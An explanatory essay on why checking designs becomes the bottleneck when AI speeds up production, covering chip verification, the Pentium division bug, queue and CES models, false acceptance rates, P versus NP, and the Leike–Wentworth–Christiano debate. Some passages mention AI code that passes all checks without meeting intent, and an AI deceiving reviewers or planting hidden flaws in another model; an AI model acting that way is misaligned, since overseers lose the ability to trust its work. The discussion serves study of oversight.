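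Estimates of the gap between growth in manufacturing and design capability differed. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, recalls a 1997 warning by SEMATECH, a research consortium of chipmakers, that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 percent a year and design capability by about 20 percent. NISTEP, a Japanese institute for science policy, put annual growth at 58 percent for transistors per chip and 21 percent for each design engineer's productivity. Over ten years, the team needed to design a full chip would grow to almost five times its original size at SEMATECH's rates and about 14 times at NISTEP's.

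Design teams did not grow nearly that much, because engineers found ways to produce more circuitry per person. They wrote RTL for synthesis tools instead of specifying individual gates. They also began to reuse blocks from earlier chips and buy blocks from other companies. ITRS estimated that the chip for a handheld computer cost about $15 million to design in 2001, and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design technology since 1993. These are estimates, not records of actual spending, but the difference is 23-fold, so the savings would be large even if the estimates were quite inaccurate.

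These improvements did not reduce the work of checking to the same extent. A reused block may come with its own tests, which saves effort, but engineers still have to check how it works with the rest of the design. A designer could add ten more queues to the ten four-slot queues described earlier by copying a few lines of RTL. This would double the number of queues but square the number of combined situations, from about ten trillion (10¹³) to about 10²⁶. Siemens EDA's *Out of the verification crisis* argues that a "more ominous" gap has therefore opened in verification, whose complexity grows much faster than the number of transistors.

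The 2001 roadmap and ITRS (2007) both reported that design and verification took months or years, with high uncertainty, while manufacturing took weeks, with little uncertainty. The 2007 edition called the cost of design the greatest threat to the roadmap's continuation and noted that respins multiplied the one-off costs of manufacturing.

Chip companies responded mainly by hiring more people to check designs. Between 2007 and 2022, the average number of design engineers on a custom-chip project grew by 2.7 percent a year and the number of verification engineers by 6.2 percent, according to Siemens EDA. That adds up to about 49 percent more design engineers and 147 percent more verification engineers. By 2012, the number of verification engineers had already risen by 75 percent, and projects had about one for each design engineer. SemiWiki gives almost identical totals for 2014 to 2022, but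 those dates seem to be a mistake because so much of the growth came earlier.

This helps explain why verification's share of project time has stayed near half. Companies kept it there by adding people, which costs money and depends on a supply of trained engineers.

### The Pentium's division bug

A bug that leads to a respin is expensive, but the manufacturer usually finds it before customers do. In 1994, however, Intel had already sold large numbers of its Pentium processor when users learned that it sometimes divided incorrectly.

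The Pentium divided much as people do long division, finding one digit of the answer at a time. It worked in base 4 and allowed each digit to be anything from −2 to 2. The circuit read each digit from a table, using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder so far. Five entries that the circuit could reach contained 0 when they should have contained 2. If a division used one of those entries, the remainder became too large for later steps to correct.

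The Pentium got few divisions wrong. One was 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, for which it gave 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Intel calculated that only about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers would produce a wrong answer. A simulation running 2,000 random divisions a second would have needed about 52 days, on average, to find an error.

Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found the bug while adding up long series of fractions for research on prime numbers. His results from a Pentium disagreed with those from other computers, and he spent months ruling out other causes before telling colleagues in October 1994. Nicely had not set out to test the chip, but running the same calculation on different computers served as a partial oracle.

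Intel's engineers already knew about the bug and considered it minor. The company estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would see a wrong result once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for customers who could show they needed accurate division. After weeks of bad publicity, it offered a replacement to anyone who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the cost.

Intel's estimate of one error every 27,000 years may have been reasonable for a single spreadsheet user. But Intel had sold chips with the same faulty lookup table to millions of people, some of whom ran billions of divisions. Customers could not easily tell which of their past results were wrong. Dijkstra's argument that multiplication has too many possible inputs to test them all applies to division too.

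The episode helped persuade Intel to check its arithmetic circuits with mathematical proof, a method called formal verification. In 2001, Intel engineer Bob Bentley reported that formal verification had found more than 100 logic bugs in the Pentium 4. He believed that the company's other checks before manufacture would have missed about 20 of them. Those 20 included one bug in the circuit for adding and one in the circuit for multiplying, and Bentley wrote that either could have led to a recall like the one in 1994.

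Intel later went further with its Core i7 processor. Roope Kaivola and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had made formal verification the main check on the execution cluster, which carries out the chip's basic operations, and had dropped coverage-driven testing of that part entirely. The work took about twenty person-years, but the proofs covered cases that random tests might never have reached.

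### Circuits written by AI

AI systems can now write RTL from a description in ordinary language, so Chen and colleagues expect verification to take a larger share of the work. Suppose a block takes ten days to write and twenty to check. If an AI system writes it in one day, checking rises from 67 percent of the work to 95 percent, even though it still takes twenty days. Total checking time rises only if the team uses the saved time to write more blocks, or if the AI system's code needs more checking than an engineer's.

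Chen and colleagues thought that AI-written code did need more checking. Their report, which grew out of a December 2024 workshop, describes frontier models' RTL for complex designs as "riddled with a prohibitively large number of bugs". Simple prompts produced many bugs even in small designs without advanced features. The report cites these bugs as one of the main reasons AI had not yet delivered the expected productivity.

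It attributes this to the models' tendency to make things up and to the ambiguity of ordinary language. A prompt that asks for "a queue that rejects writes when it is full" does not specify whether a full queue should accept a write when a read arrives in the same cycle. A model has to choose, and may choose differently from the engineer who designed the neighboring block.

SemiWiki cites a rule of thumb that new code written by human engineers contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, whatever the language. An AI system that matched this rate could still overwhelm a verification team, because at 10,000 lines a day it would produce 150 to 500 bugs a day.

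A 2025 test called CVDP, from researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere, gave a more precise measure. It contains 783 chip design and verification problems written by experienced hardware engineers. The best models tested solved no more than 34 percent of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. AI laboratories have since replaced those models, and those the workshop discussed, with much more capable systems, so the results are a poor guide to how many bugs the RTL of late 2026 contains.

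Developers have also stopped relying on first attempts. Zheng and colleagues describe systems that compile and simulate their own RTL, then use the error messages to revise the code until it passes. This removes many bugs that the tests can detect. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a repair can pass every available check without doing what the specification's writers intended. An AI system given the faulty four-slot queue and its ten-cycle test would have no reason to change the code, because the queue passes.

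## The arithmetic of a checking bottleneck

In the earlier example, a circuit block takes ten days to write and twenty to check. If an AI system writes it in one day, the whole job only drops from 30 days to 21. Simple formulas can estimate how much a team gains from faster production, and what happens to waiting times and errors when the team produces more. Each formula rests on assumptions that suit some kinds of work better than others.

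### The serial limit

Suppose a team produces a design and then checks it, and production takes a share f of the total time. If production becomes s times as fast and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes this many times as fast:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers that split their work among several processors.

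If checking takes half the schedule, production's share of the time, f, is 0.5. Making production ten times as fast then makes the whole job 1.8 times as fast. Even instant production would only halve the schedule, because checking would take as long as before. The limit on the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − f), which is lower when production takes a smaller share of the time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) gives the example of a hardware project that spends 20 percent of its time on production. Making production twenty times as fast makes the project 1.235 times as fast, and no production speed-up could make it more than 1.25 times as fast.

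Software engineers describe something similar. According to *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), written from inside a large organization, a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest gains in software development as a whole. In *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026), a small interview study, one developer estimated that reviewing AI-written code by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. If that is right, instant generation would make the two steps together only 1.25 to 1.33 times as fast.

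Real projects rarely follow such a strict order, as Wang points out. Chip teams check some blocks while still writing others. If engineers could check each part of the block above as soon as somebody wrote it, the job would take little more than 20 days even at the old writing speed, and faster writing would save almost nothing. Faster writing also saves nothing if the code is ready on Monday instead of Wednesday but the review is on Friday. AI may speed up checking too. If it also halved the 20 days of checking, the job would take 11 days instead of 30.

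Teams can also avoid repeating some checks, because some of the old results still hold after engineers change a design. In an example with invented numbers, Wang divides 100 units of time into 20 for writing a change, 10 for coordination and review, and 70 for checks. Writing twenty times as fast reduces the total to 81. If the team also needs to repeat only a quarter of the checks, and spends 4 units keeping track of which results still hold, the total falls to 32.5. But a one-line change to a signal that reaches many parts of a chip can alter the whole layout. If the team has to repeat every check, the record-keeping is wasted and the total is 85.

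### Queues

The serial limit applies to one design at a time. A team that uses faster tools to produce more designs needs a different calculation, because the designs must share the same checkers.

Suppose designs arrive at random times, and a team checks them one at a time in order of arrival. It can check 10 a day on average, but the time per design varies a lot, with many short checks and a few long ones. In the standard version of this model, arrivals are independent of one another and check times follow an exponential distribution. The mean time in days from a design's arrival to the end of its check is then:

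1 / (capacity − arrivals)

To see why, let W be this mean time and L the average number of designs waiting or being checked. A new design waits for the L designs ahead of it and then for its own check. Each check takes a tenth of a day on average, so W = (L + 1)/10. When the design leaves, the designs still there are those that arrived during its stay. If 8 arrive each day, there are 8W of them on average, so L = 8W. Combining the two equations gives W = 1/(10 − 8), or half a day.

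| Arrivals per day | Mean time in the system | Designs waiting or under check |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 12 | Keeps growing | Grows by 2 a day |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day, an increase of 19 percent, makes the mean time four times as long. The team still has spare capacity, but not always when designs arrive. If nothing arrives one morning, the checkers sit idle, and they can't recover those hours when six designs arrive in the afternoon. The closer arrivals get to capacity, the less spare time the team has to clear the queue after a busy spell.

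When 12 designs arrive each day and the team still finishes 10, the queue grows by about two a day. After 50 working days, about 100 designs are waiting, and a new one will take about ten working days to reach the front.

Designs that fail a check and come back can overload a team that seems to have enough capacity. Suppose a team can do 10 checks a day and receives 8 new designs a day. If one in five checks sends the design back for another, the team faces 8/0.8 = 10 checks a day, which equals its capacity. With random arrivals, the queue then grows without limit.

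*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which waiting also depends on how much the work varies from task to task. In the example above, the wait before a check starts would halve if every check took exactly the same time. AI may make task times vary more. The paper compares a team that does each task by hand, in about an hour, with one that spends half an hour reviewing an AI draft. In 15 percent of cases, the review misses a mistake that takes the team another 2 hours 20 minutes on average to fix. The AI route still takes less working time, at an average of 51 minutes per task. But when tasks arrive at a rate of one every two hours, they wait an average of about 42 minutes before anyone starts on them, compared with 33 for the team that works by hand, because an occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it.

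The result reverses when the team is busy. At nine tasks every ten hours, the wait is about three hours with AI and five without, because the time saved per task matters more than the uneven workload. These numbers are illustrative, but a team could measure its own by recording the total human time each AI-assisted task takes, including later repairs.

Bartolucci and Vivo also calculate how a reviewer should respond to a growing queue. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so the best policy is to skip more of the drafts that look fairly safe. In their example, the reviewer at first skips drafts with less than an 11 percent chance of containing an error. When risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, the reviewer skips those with less than a 33 percent chance. Real reviewers may behave differently from this ideal one, but the calculation gives a reason to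 doubt that a false acceptance rate measured in a quiet month will hold in a busy one.

The alternative is to limit what enters the queue. A team that can check 10 designs a day and receives 12 could turn away four a day, which would cut the mean time to half a day. Wang suggests using low-effort filters to decide which designs reach the more demanding check, but warns against letting a filter replace a required check.

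### Complementary inputs

The queue model, in which designs beyond the team's capacity add nothing to its output, may be too strict. A team with plenty of code and few reviewers might ask its AI system for more tests and clearer explanations, so that each review takes less time.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which firms change the ratio between two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent and output stays the same. It is zero for bicycle frames and wheels, because every bicycle needs two wheels however cheap frames become, and very high for two brands of the same flour. At an elasticity of 0.25, a firm would use only about 2.5 percent less review per line of code if reviewers' time became 10 percent more expensive relative to code.

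The CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution", calculates output from two such inputs:

Y = (a·Xʳ + (1 − a)·Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is output, X is the input that AI makes plentiful, such as code, and H is the human work that has to follow. The weight a reflects how much output depends on X, and σ is the elasticity of substitution.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for software development, which makes r equal to −3. Suppose for illustration that the two inputs have equal weight and both start at 1, so that output is also 1. If the amount of code doubles, output rises to (½ × ⅛ + ½)^(−1/3), or about 1.21. As the amount of code grows without limit, its term in the formula approaches zero, and output approaches (½)^(−1/3), or about 1.26. Unlimited code from AI therefore raises output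 by only about 26 percent, and a tenfold increase in code achieves almost all of that gain.

This limit depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5, unlimited code would double output, and at 0.75 it would multiply output by eight. At 1 or above there is no limit. The calculation also assumes that human work stays the same. If developers used the time they saved writing code to review it, H would rise. With unlimited code and twice as much review, output would be about 2.5 times its original level.

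### What AI coding tools did to software releases

Demirer and colleagues based their estimate on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' work with Microsoft's internal data on who used its AI tools. These tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which complete whole tasks alone.

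People often start using a new tool when they are about to do a lot of work, so a simple before-and-after comparison of activity would exaggerate the tool's effect. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active at the same time of year, one year earlier. They used the previous year because developers who seemed not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. They then compared how far each person's activity 21 to 30 weeks after the adoption date had moved from its earlier average.

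| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases (published versions) | +10% | +20% | No estimate |

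For developers who use all three kinds of tool, Demirer and colleagues report 180 percent more commits, 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases. Each figure is the sum of the tools' separate effects. The releases figure includes no effect from autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves.

All these numbers are averages of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as one who goes from 100 to 200. Interactive agents raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers and by 62 percent among the most active quarter. Total work therefore rose by less than the averages suggest. Some of the increase may also come from busy periods that the matching failed to remove, since developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool that does not use AI, also made 23 percent more commits.

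Demirer and colleagues fitted the CES function to the results for autocomplete, because it helps only with writing code. Most of the gain disappeared between lines of code and files, and that early drop points to a low elasticity. The best fit gave the output of each stage a weight of 0.75 in the next, instead of the 0.5 in the example above, which raises the limit for a single stage from 26 to 59 percent. But their model has five stages after code is written, and the gain shrinks at each one. With the fitted values, unlimited code and no other help would raise releases by only about 9 percent. In this model, autocomplete had already produced nearly all of the gain possible from faster code-writing alone.

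Interactive agents raised releases by more than that, and they raised files, commits and pull requests by much more than the fitted model predicted. Demirer and colleagues think this is because agents also help with the later stages. If so, the bottleneck moves as the tools improve. Their sample covers developers who adopted agents in 2025. The effect on early users of one agent, Claude Code, rose sharply after a better model came out that November, so tools in late 2026 may well have larger effects on releases.

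The study shows a wide gap between code and releases, but it is weaker evidence that reviewing causes the gap. It did not measure how long reviews took or how many changes were waiting for one. It counted pull requests when developers opened them, so most of the fall from 741 to 20 percent happened before formal review began. Developers' own checking might explain some of that earlier fall, but so might the longer code that AI systems tend to write. Demirer and colleagues point out that longer code cannot explain why releases rose less than pull requests.

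Slow review is only one possible reason for that later drop. A team that publishes a new version every month publishes twelve a year, however much code each one contains. The number of releases is also hard to estimate, because most developers in the sample had none before adopting AI and had to be left out. Releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code users, but the estimated changes for the two other products listed separately were close to zero.

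Users can be a bottleneck too. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, but each month's new apps together got no more ratings in their first three months than before. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have time to discover them. More checking would help only if the apps are poor.

Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer blames ways of working that predate AI. Demirer suggests moving people and money to the later stages, such as merging changes and maintaining products. That would raise H in the CES formula.

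### Faulty designs among the accepted ones

The calculations so far leave out how many accepted designs are faulty. Suppose a check passes 95 percent of sound designs and 2 percent of faulty ones. The proportion of accepted designs that are faulty depends on the proportion of faulty designs among those checked, so it is not necessarily 2 percent.

| Of 1,000 candidates | If 10% are sound | If 1% are sound |
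|---|---|---|
| Sound designs submitted | 100 | 10 |
| Faulty designs submitted | 900 | 990 |
| Sound designs accepted | 95 | 9.5 |
| Faulty designs accepted | 18 | 19.8 |
| Faulty share of accepted designs | 16% | 68% |

The check is equally good in both cases, and the number of faulty designs it passes hardly changes, but there are far fewer sound designs to accept alongside them.

A team can move from the first case to the second just by generating more designs. Suppose it asks an AI system for 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000, and the extra 9,000 are all faulty. It still accepts 95 sound designs but now also accepts 198 faulty ones, so 68 percent of the accepted designs are faulty. To get back to 16 percent, it would need a check that passes about 0.2 percent of faulty designs instead of 2 percent.

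A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, the two together pass 0.04 percent of faulty designs. If 1 percent of candidates are sound, the faulty share of accepted designs would then fall from 68 percent to about 4 percent. But if both checks rely on the same misreading of the specification, the second will pass many of the faulty designs that the first passed.

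### The contamination threshold

A search for new designs tends to find the easy ones first. After that, more and more of its candidates are faulty or repeat designs it has already found. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyzes how this affects AI systems that generate candidates, check them, keep the ones that pass and train on the results.

They divide the candidates into new sound ones, with share M, faulty ones, with share U, and sound ones that the system has already found. Let p be the share of sound designs that the check passes and d its false acceptance rate. Among the newly accepted designs, the faulty share is approximately:

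dU / (pM + dU)

This is the same calculation as in the table, except that repeats don't count. To keep the faulty share at or below some limit F, the false acceptance rate must satisfy:

d ≤ pMF / (U(1 − F))

Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination threshold. Suppose a team will tolerate a faulty share of 10 percent, its check passes 95 percent of sound designs, and 90 percent of its candidates are faulty. If the other 10 percent are all new sound designs, the check can pass up to 1.2 percent of faulty ones. Later in the search, perhaps only 1 percent of candidates are new and sound, while 9 percent are repeats. The check can then pass only 0.12 percent of faulty designs, so a check that was good enough at the start can become too weak without changing.

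Training can make this worse. If the system learns from a faulty design that passed, it may generate similar designs, and some of those may pass too.

The formula applies to what the system accepts in one round, not to everything it has collected. It assumes that the same new design rarely appears twice in a round and that each candidate is checked independently. Proof checkers largely avoid the problem because they do not accept invalid proofs.

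Avestimehr and colleagues also consider what happens when the team has a fixed budget and checks every candidate. If generating a candidate costs g, checking it costs k and the budget is B, the expected number of new sound designs in a round is about:

B / (g + k) × pM

When checking a candidate takes much longer than generating one, generation time hardly matters, and the number of discoveries depends on how many candidates the team has time to check. Suppose a team has 1,000 hours, and each candidate takes one hour to generate and nine to check. The team can generate and check 100 candidates. If generation took no time, the team could check 111. If checking took half as long instead, the team could generate and check 181.

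Both problems get worse as a search goes on. Suppose that doubling the effort spent on a check halves its false acceptance rate. When new sound designs become one-tenth as common, the team needs one-tenth the false acceptance rate, so each check takes 90 hours instead of nine. The team can process only 10 or 11 candidates, and each is one-tenth as likely to be new and sound. The same budget yields about one-ninetieth as many discoveries.

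That calculation depends on how quickly extra effort improves the check, and Avestimehr and colleagues have no measurements of this. Their model leaves out delays and any tendency for a check to repeat the same mistake. They also offer no general rule for teams that check only their most promising candidates, because the best policy depends on how well the team can rank them, and picking the top scorers introduces its own errors.

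### Choosing a model

The serial limit applies to a single project with a fixed scope, where most of the checking must wait for the design. To apply it to a chip, an engineer would need to know which checks delay the schedule. The survey finding that verification takes about half of project time does not show this, because much of that work happens while design continues.

The queue model applies when a steady stream of separate designs shares the same checkers, as with code reviews and applications to England's Building Safety Regulator. Real waits can be longer than the simple formula predicts because designs often arrive in surges, as they did when developers hurried to apply before the new levy.

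The CES function is more useful for a whole company or industry over months or years, when people have time to change how they combine AI output with their own work. It can summarize how much of a gain reaches the final product, but it cannot show which step is the bottleneck.

Error rates matter most in searches where the great majority of candidates are faulty, such as the search for a new molecule or algorithm. They also matter whenever a team speeds up its checks to shorten a queue. Suppose the team that receives 12 designs a day shortens each check so that it can complete 13 a day. By the queue formula, the mean time falls to one day. But if the shorter check passes 4 percent of faulty designs instead of 2 percent, and 10 percent of the designs are sound, the faulty share of what the team accepts rises from 16 to 27 percent.

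## Is checking a design easier than producing it?

People often justify handing difficult work to AI systems by arguing that checking a result is easier than producing it. More precisely, they claim that, for a given task, deciding whether a result meets a given standard takes less effort than producing one that does. The AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025).

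Checking a design can be easier than producing it and still take an enormous amount of work. If a chip takes 1,000 person-years to design and 500 to check, checking is easier, but the company still has to find 500 person-years of labor to do it.

Whether the claim is true also depends on what the checker has to do. Suppose a programmer has written a banking app, and a colleague checks it. The colleague might have to do any of these jobs:

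- Confirm one given answer. A customer reports that the app crashes when someone enters a negative amount, and the colleague enters one to see.
- Find a fault if there is one. The colleague searches the code for anything that could go wrong.
- Establish that there is no fault. The colleague has to show that nothing a customer could ever do would make the app misbehave.

Confirming the crash takes a minute, but finding it without the customer's report might take a week. That search can stop as soon as it finds the crash. Showing that the app has no faults may take much longer than writing it did, because a search that finds no faults proves there are none only if it covered every possibility.

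### Answers with short certificates

Computer scientists have a precise version of the claim. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP because a completed grid is a certificate. The program only has to check that the grid matches the printed clues and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit once.

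P is the class of questions that a program can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, but nobody has published a proof that NP contains anything more. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that the question was still open in late November 2026 and that most computer scientists believe the two classes differ. The theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put the probability that they differ at 96 percent. Aaronson had lowered this estimate from 97 to 95 percent after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the stronger conjecture that some NP problems take exponential time to solve, then raised it by a point when both companies proved an algebraic analogue of the conjecture that P and NP differ.

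Most computer scientists believe that some problems have no quick general method of solution, even though anyone can quickly confirm an answer. This supports the claim that checking is easier than producing, but only when checking means confirming a given answer. By definition, a problem in the class NP has a short, quickly checkable proof for every "yes" answer, but not necessarily for a "no". A sudoku setter, for example, has to make sure that a puzzle has no second solution, and one completed grid doesn't show that. A computer can quickly search an ordinary sudoku for a second solution, but for much larger grids, nobody knows of a form of short proof that would work for every puzzle.

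### Claims about every input

Engineers who compare two versions of a circuit have the same difficulty as the sudoku setter. An input that makes the outputs differ is a short certificate that the versions are not equivalent, and an engineer can confirm it by simulating each version once. A claim of equivalence, however, covers every input. Nobody knows of a type of certificate for equivalence that is always short, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. SAT solvers can write out proofs, but for some formulas the kind of reasoning most solvers use requires exponentially long ones.

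The conjecture that P and NP differ, which people cite to show that checking is easy, also implies that an important kind of checking is hard, because no program could quickly decide equivalence for all circuits. If such a program existed, someone could use it to find out whether a logical formula has a solution. They would turn the formula into a circuit that outputs 1 for each solution and 0 otherwise, then compare it with a circuit that always outputs 0. The two would be equivalent exactly when the formula has no solution. Computer scientists can translate every NP question into such a formula, so the program would answer all of them quickly, and P would equal NP.

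Circuits with memory are even harder to check, because a short description can produce a very long sequence of states. For example, a few lines of RTL can describe a 64-bit counter, and a circuit might misbehave only when that counter reaches its highest value. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would take about 292 years to get there, so nobody could confirm the fault by replaying the run. A tool might find a shortcut for a simple counter, but in the worst case a compactly described system may have no short certificate for either a fault or its correctness.

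A chip has a fixed amount of memory, so a model checker with unlimited time would eventually finish. For a program with no limit on its memory, the checker may never finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If a halting checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a more general result. If some programs have a behavioral property, such as sometimes printing a password, and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

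### Staying away from the hardest cases

These results apply to methods that must handle every possible case, but engineers can choose which cases they create. *Equivalence Checking and Simulation By Computing Range Reduction* (2015) reports that equivalence checkers that exploit similarities between two circuits work well even on quite large circuits if their structures are very similar. These checkers do worse as the circuits become less alike, and methods that ignore similarity scale very poorly. A synthesis tool that changes a circuit in small steps therefore makes its output easier to check than a tool that rearranges everything at once, even if both outputs are correct.

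Repetition within a design also makes it easier to check. Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with 113 pairs of matching points in their industrial circuit, but many had the same structure as an earlier pair, so only 48 needed a proof.

Programmers can avoid hard cases too. A program with no loops or recursion always halts. A checker that accepts only such programs will reject many others that halt, but it will never accept one that runs forever, and programmers who know the rule can write programs that pass. Turing's result means that no checker can accept every program that halts and reject all the others, but a team can still choose to use only programs it can check.

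### From a sudoku to a pension reform

Solving a sudoku by hand might take half an hour, but checking the completed grid takes a minute or two. The grid is correct if it matches the clues and each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, so this check rules out every possible fault.

The gap is even larger for factoring. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives an example in which one person multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asks another to recover them. A computer can check proposed factors in a split second by multiplying them, but finding them is practically impossible with publicly known methods on ordinary computers. Checking becomes the harder part if the task is instead to produce a number that is the product of two primes. Anyone with a computer can make one in moments, but someone who receives only the 2,000-digit result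 would have to factor it to check. If the producer includes the two primes, checking is easy again.

One wrong product proves that a 64-bit multiplier is faulty, but showing that it has no faults takes a mathematical proof. The specialized tools described earlier can prove some multipliers correct in minutes, but they took decades of research to develop. If they were used on only one multiplier, checking it would take far more work than designing it, since a designer can copy a multiplier from a textbook in an afternoon. Spread over thousands of multipliers, the research adds very little work to each one.

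A bridge designer has to choose a shape, materials and a method of construction. An engineer who checks the bridge starts with those choices made and recalculates the forces using established laws of mechanics. Building codes specify the loads and safety margins, so the engineer doesn't need to predict exactly when each beam would fail. Checking usually takes much less work than designing, but it covers only the dangers that the codes' writers thought of. London's Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed sideways under walking crowds, an effect the codes of the time did not cover.

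A large code change by an unfamiliar author is harder to check than the same change by a close colleague. The reviewer can quickly confirm any failure by running tests, but ruling out faults requires working out what each part does, which other parts depend on it and what the author assumed. A commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a 2024 post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, points out that people writing code can stick to techniques they understand, while reviewers have to check whatever they are given. An experienced programmer might well write a simple version of a feature faster than they could become confident in a stranger's complicated one.

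Long-term policies can be the hardest to check. Wei's example is a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. A pension reform meant to last fifty years is even harder to test, because a country cannot both adopt the reform and go without it. Economists can quickly reject a reform if its budget does not add up, but if it does, they still cannot establish in advance that the reform will work.

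### Leike's case for easier evaluation

Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, set out a detailed case for relying on the asymmetry in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Leike's argument has three steps:

1. Evaluating work is easier than generating it in many different fields.
2. The same is therefore probably true of alignment research.
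3. AI systems can therefore do most of the generating, while people concentrate on evaluating, with AI help.

Leike cites NP problems and everyday examples to support the claim about many fields. Sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. Companies judge employees' work in much less time than the employees spend doing it.

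But people may have selected these examples because they are easy to judge. Fans don't watch sports they cannot follow, and companies prefer to pay for work whose results they can assess. Leike mentions dietary supplements as a market where buyers can't judge the product. Testing a supplement takes expensive laboratory equipment, and many supplements lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their makers claim.

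Leike's most precise evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Leike estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review. The conference once sent some papers to two separate review committees, which agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94 percent of the time.

Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree on 62.5 percent of them, so 77 percent agreement is less impressive than it looks. At that acceptance rate, it means that each committee would reject nearly half of the papers the other accepted. Reviewers clearly detect something in 12 hours, but both committees can be wrong about a paper they agree on.

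Leike acknowledges that success in other fields does not prove that alignment research is easy to evaluate. But he argues that if evaluation were not easy, even a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, so human research would be in trouble too. This is a good reason to hope that evaluation is possible, but it is not evidence that evaluation is quick or that it works equally well on research by an AI system.

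The plan to divide the work between AI systems and people also needs reliable evaluation, and Leike raises two doubts about that. First, work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate. For example, a malicious AI system could plant a hidden flaw in another model just by controlling the random numbers used to train it, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. Second, if code is too dangerous to run before it is reviewed, people might find it easier to rewrite it from scratch than to find a hidden flaw.

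To address such difficulties, Leike proposes having AI systems help with the evaluation. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* describes an AI system that reads a large codebase and points out possible bugs, so that a person can check each one instead of searching for them. Finding faults this way takes much less work, but the person still can't be sure that the system has reported all of them.

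### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth argues that the belief that checking is easier than solving comes from a biased sample of problems. People who study P and NP see this pattern because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, writing a program that halts is trivial, but no method can check whether an arbitrary program halts.

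Several replies object that this compares unequal tasks. The writer produces one simple program, while the checker must handle every possible program. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives the example of a pile of sand that must be more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a twelve-inch pile. Deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments, but the checker can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a checker who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back.

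Wentworth answers that this works only if the checker recognizes the doubtful cases. A producer who wants to deceive will look for a program that seems clearly fine, so the checker will have no reason to send it back.

Christiano also disputes that the intuition comes from knowing about NP. Most people have never studied NP, he argues, but they know that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one and that investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. He had already argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development.

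Wentworth replies that reviewing papers is easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answers that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty. He is right that a fair comparison must hold producers and checkers to the same standard. He adds that people can delegate work to AI if they have a meaningful chance of catching faults. That is probably enough for expense claims, where an investigator can recover the money later, but not for a design whose first serious failure would be a disaster.

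Christiano accepts that establishing the security of arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software, because an attacker can hide a flaw anywhere and the defender has to look everywhere. But he argues that AI systems could do the searching, since people can usually confirm a flaw easily once it is pointed out. Another commenter objects that a team could keep finding and fixing flaws forever without gaining a good reason to believe that none remain.

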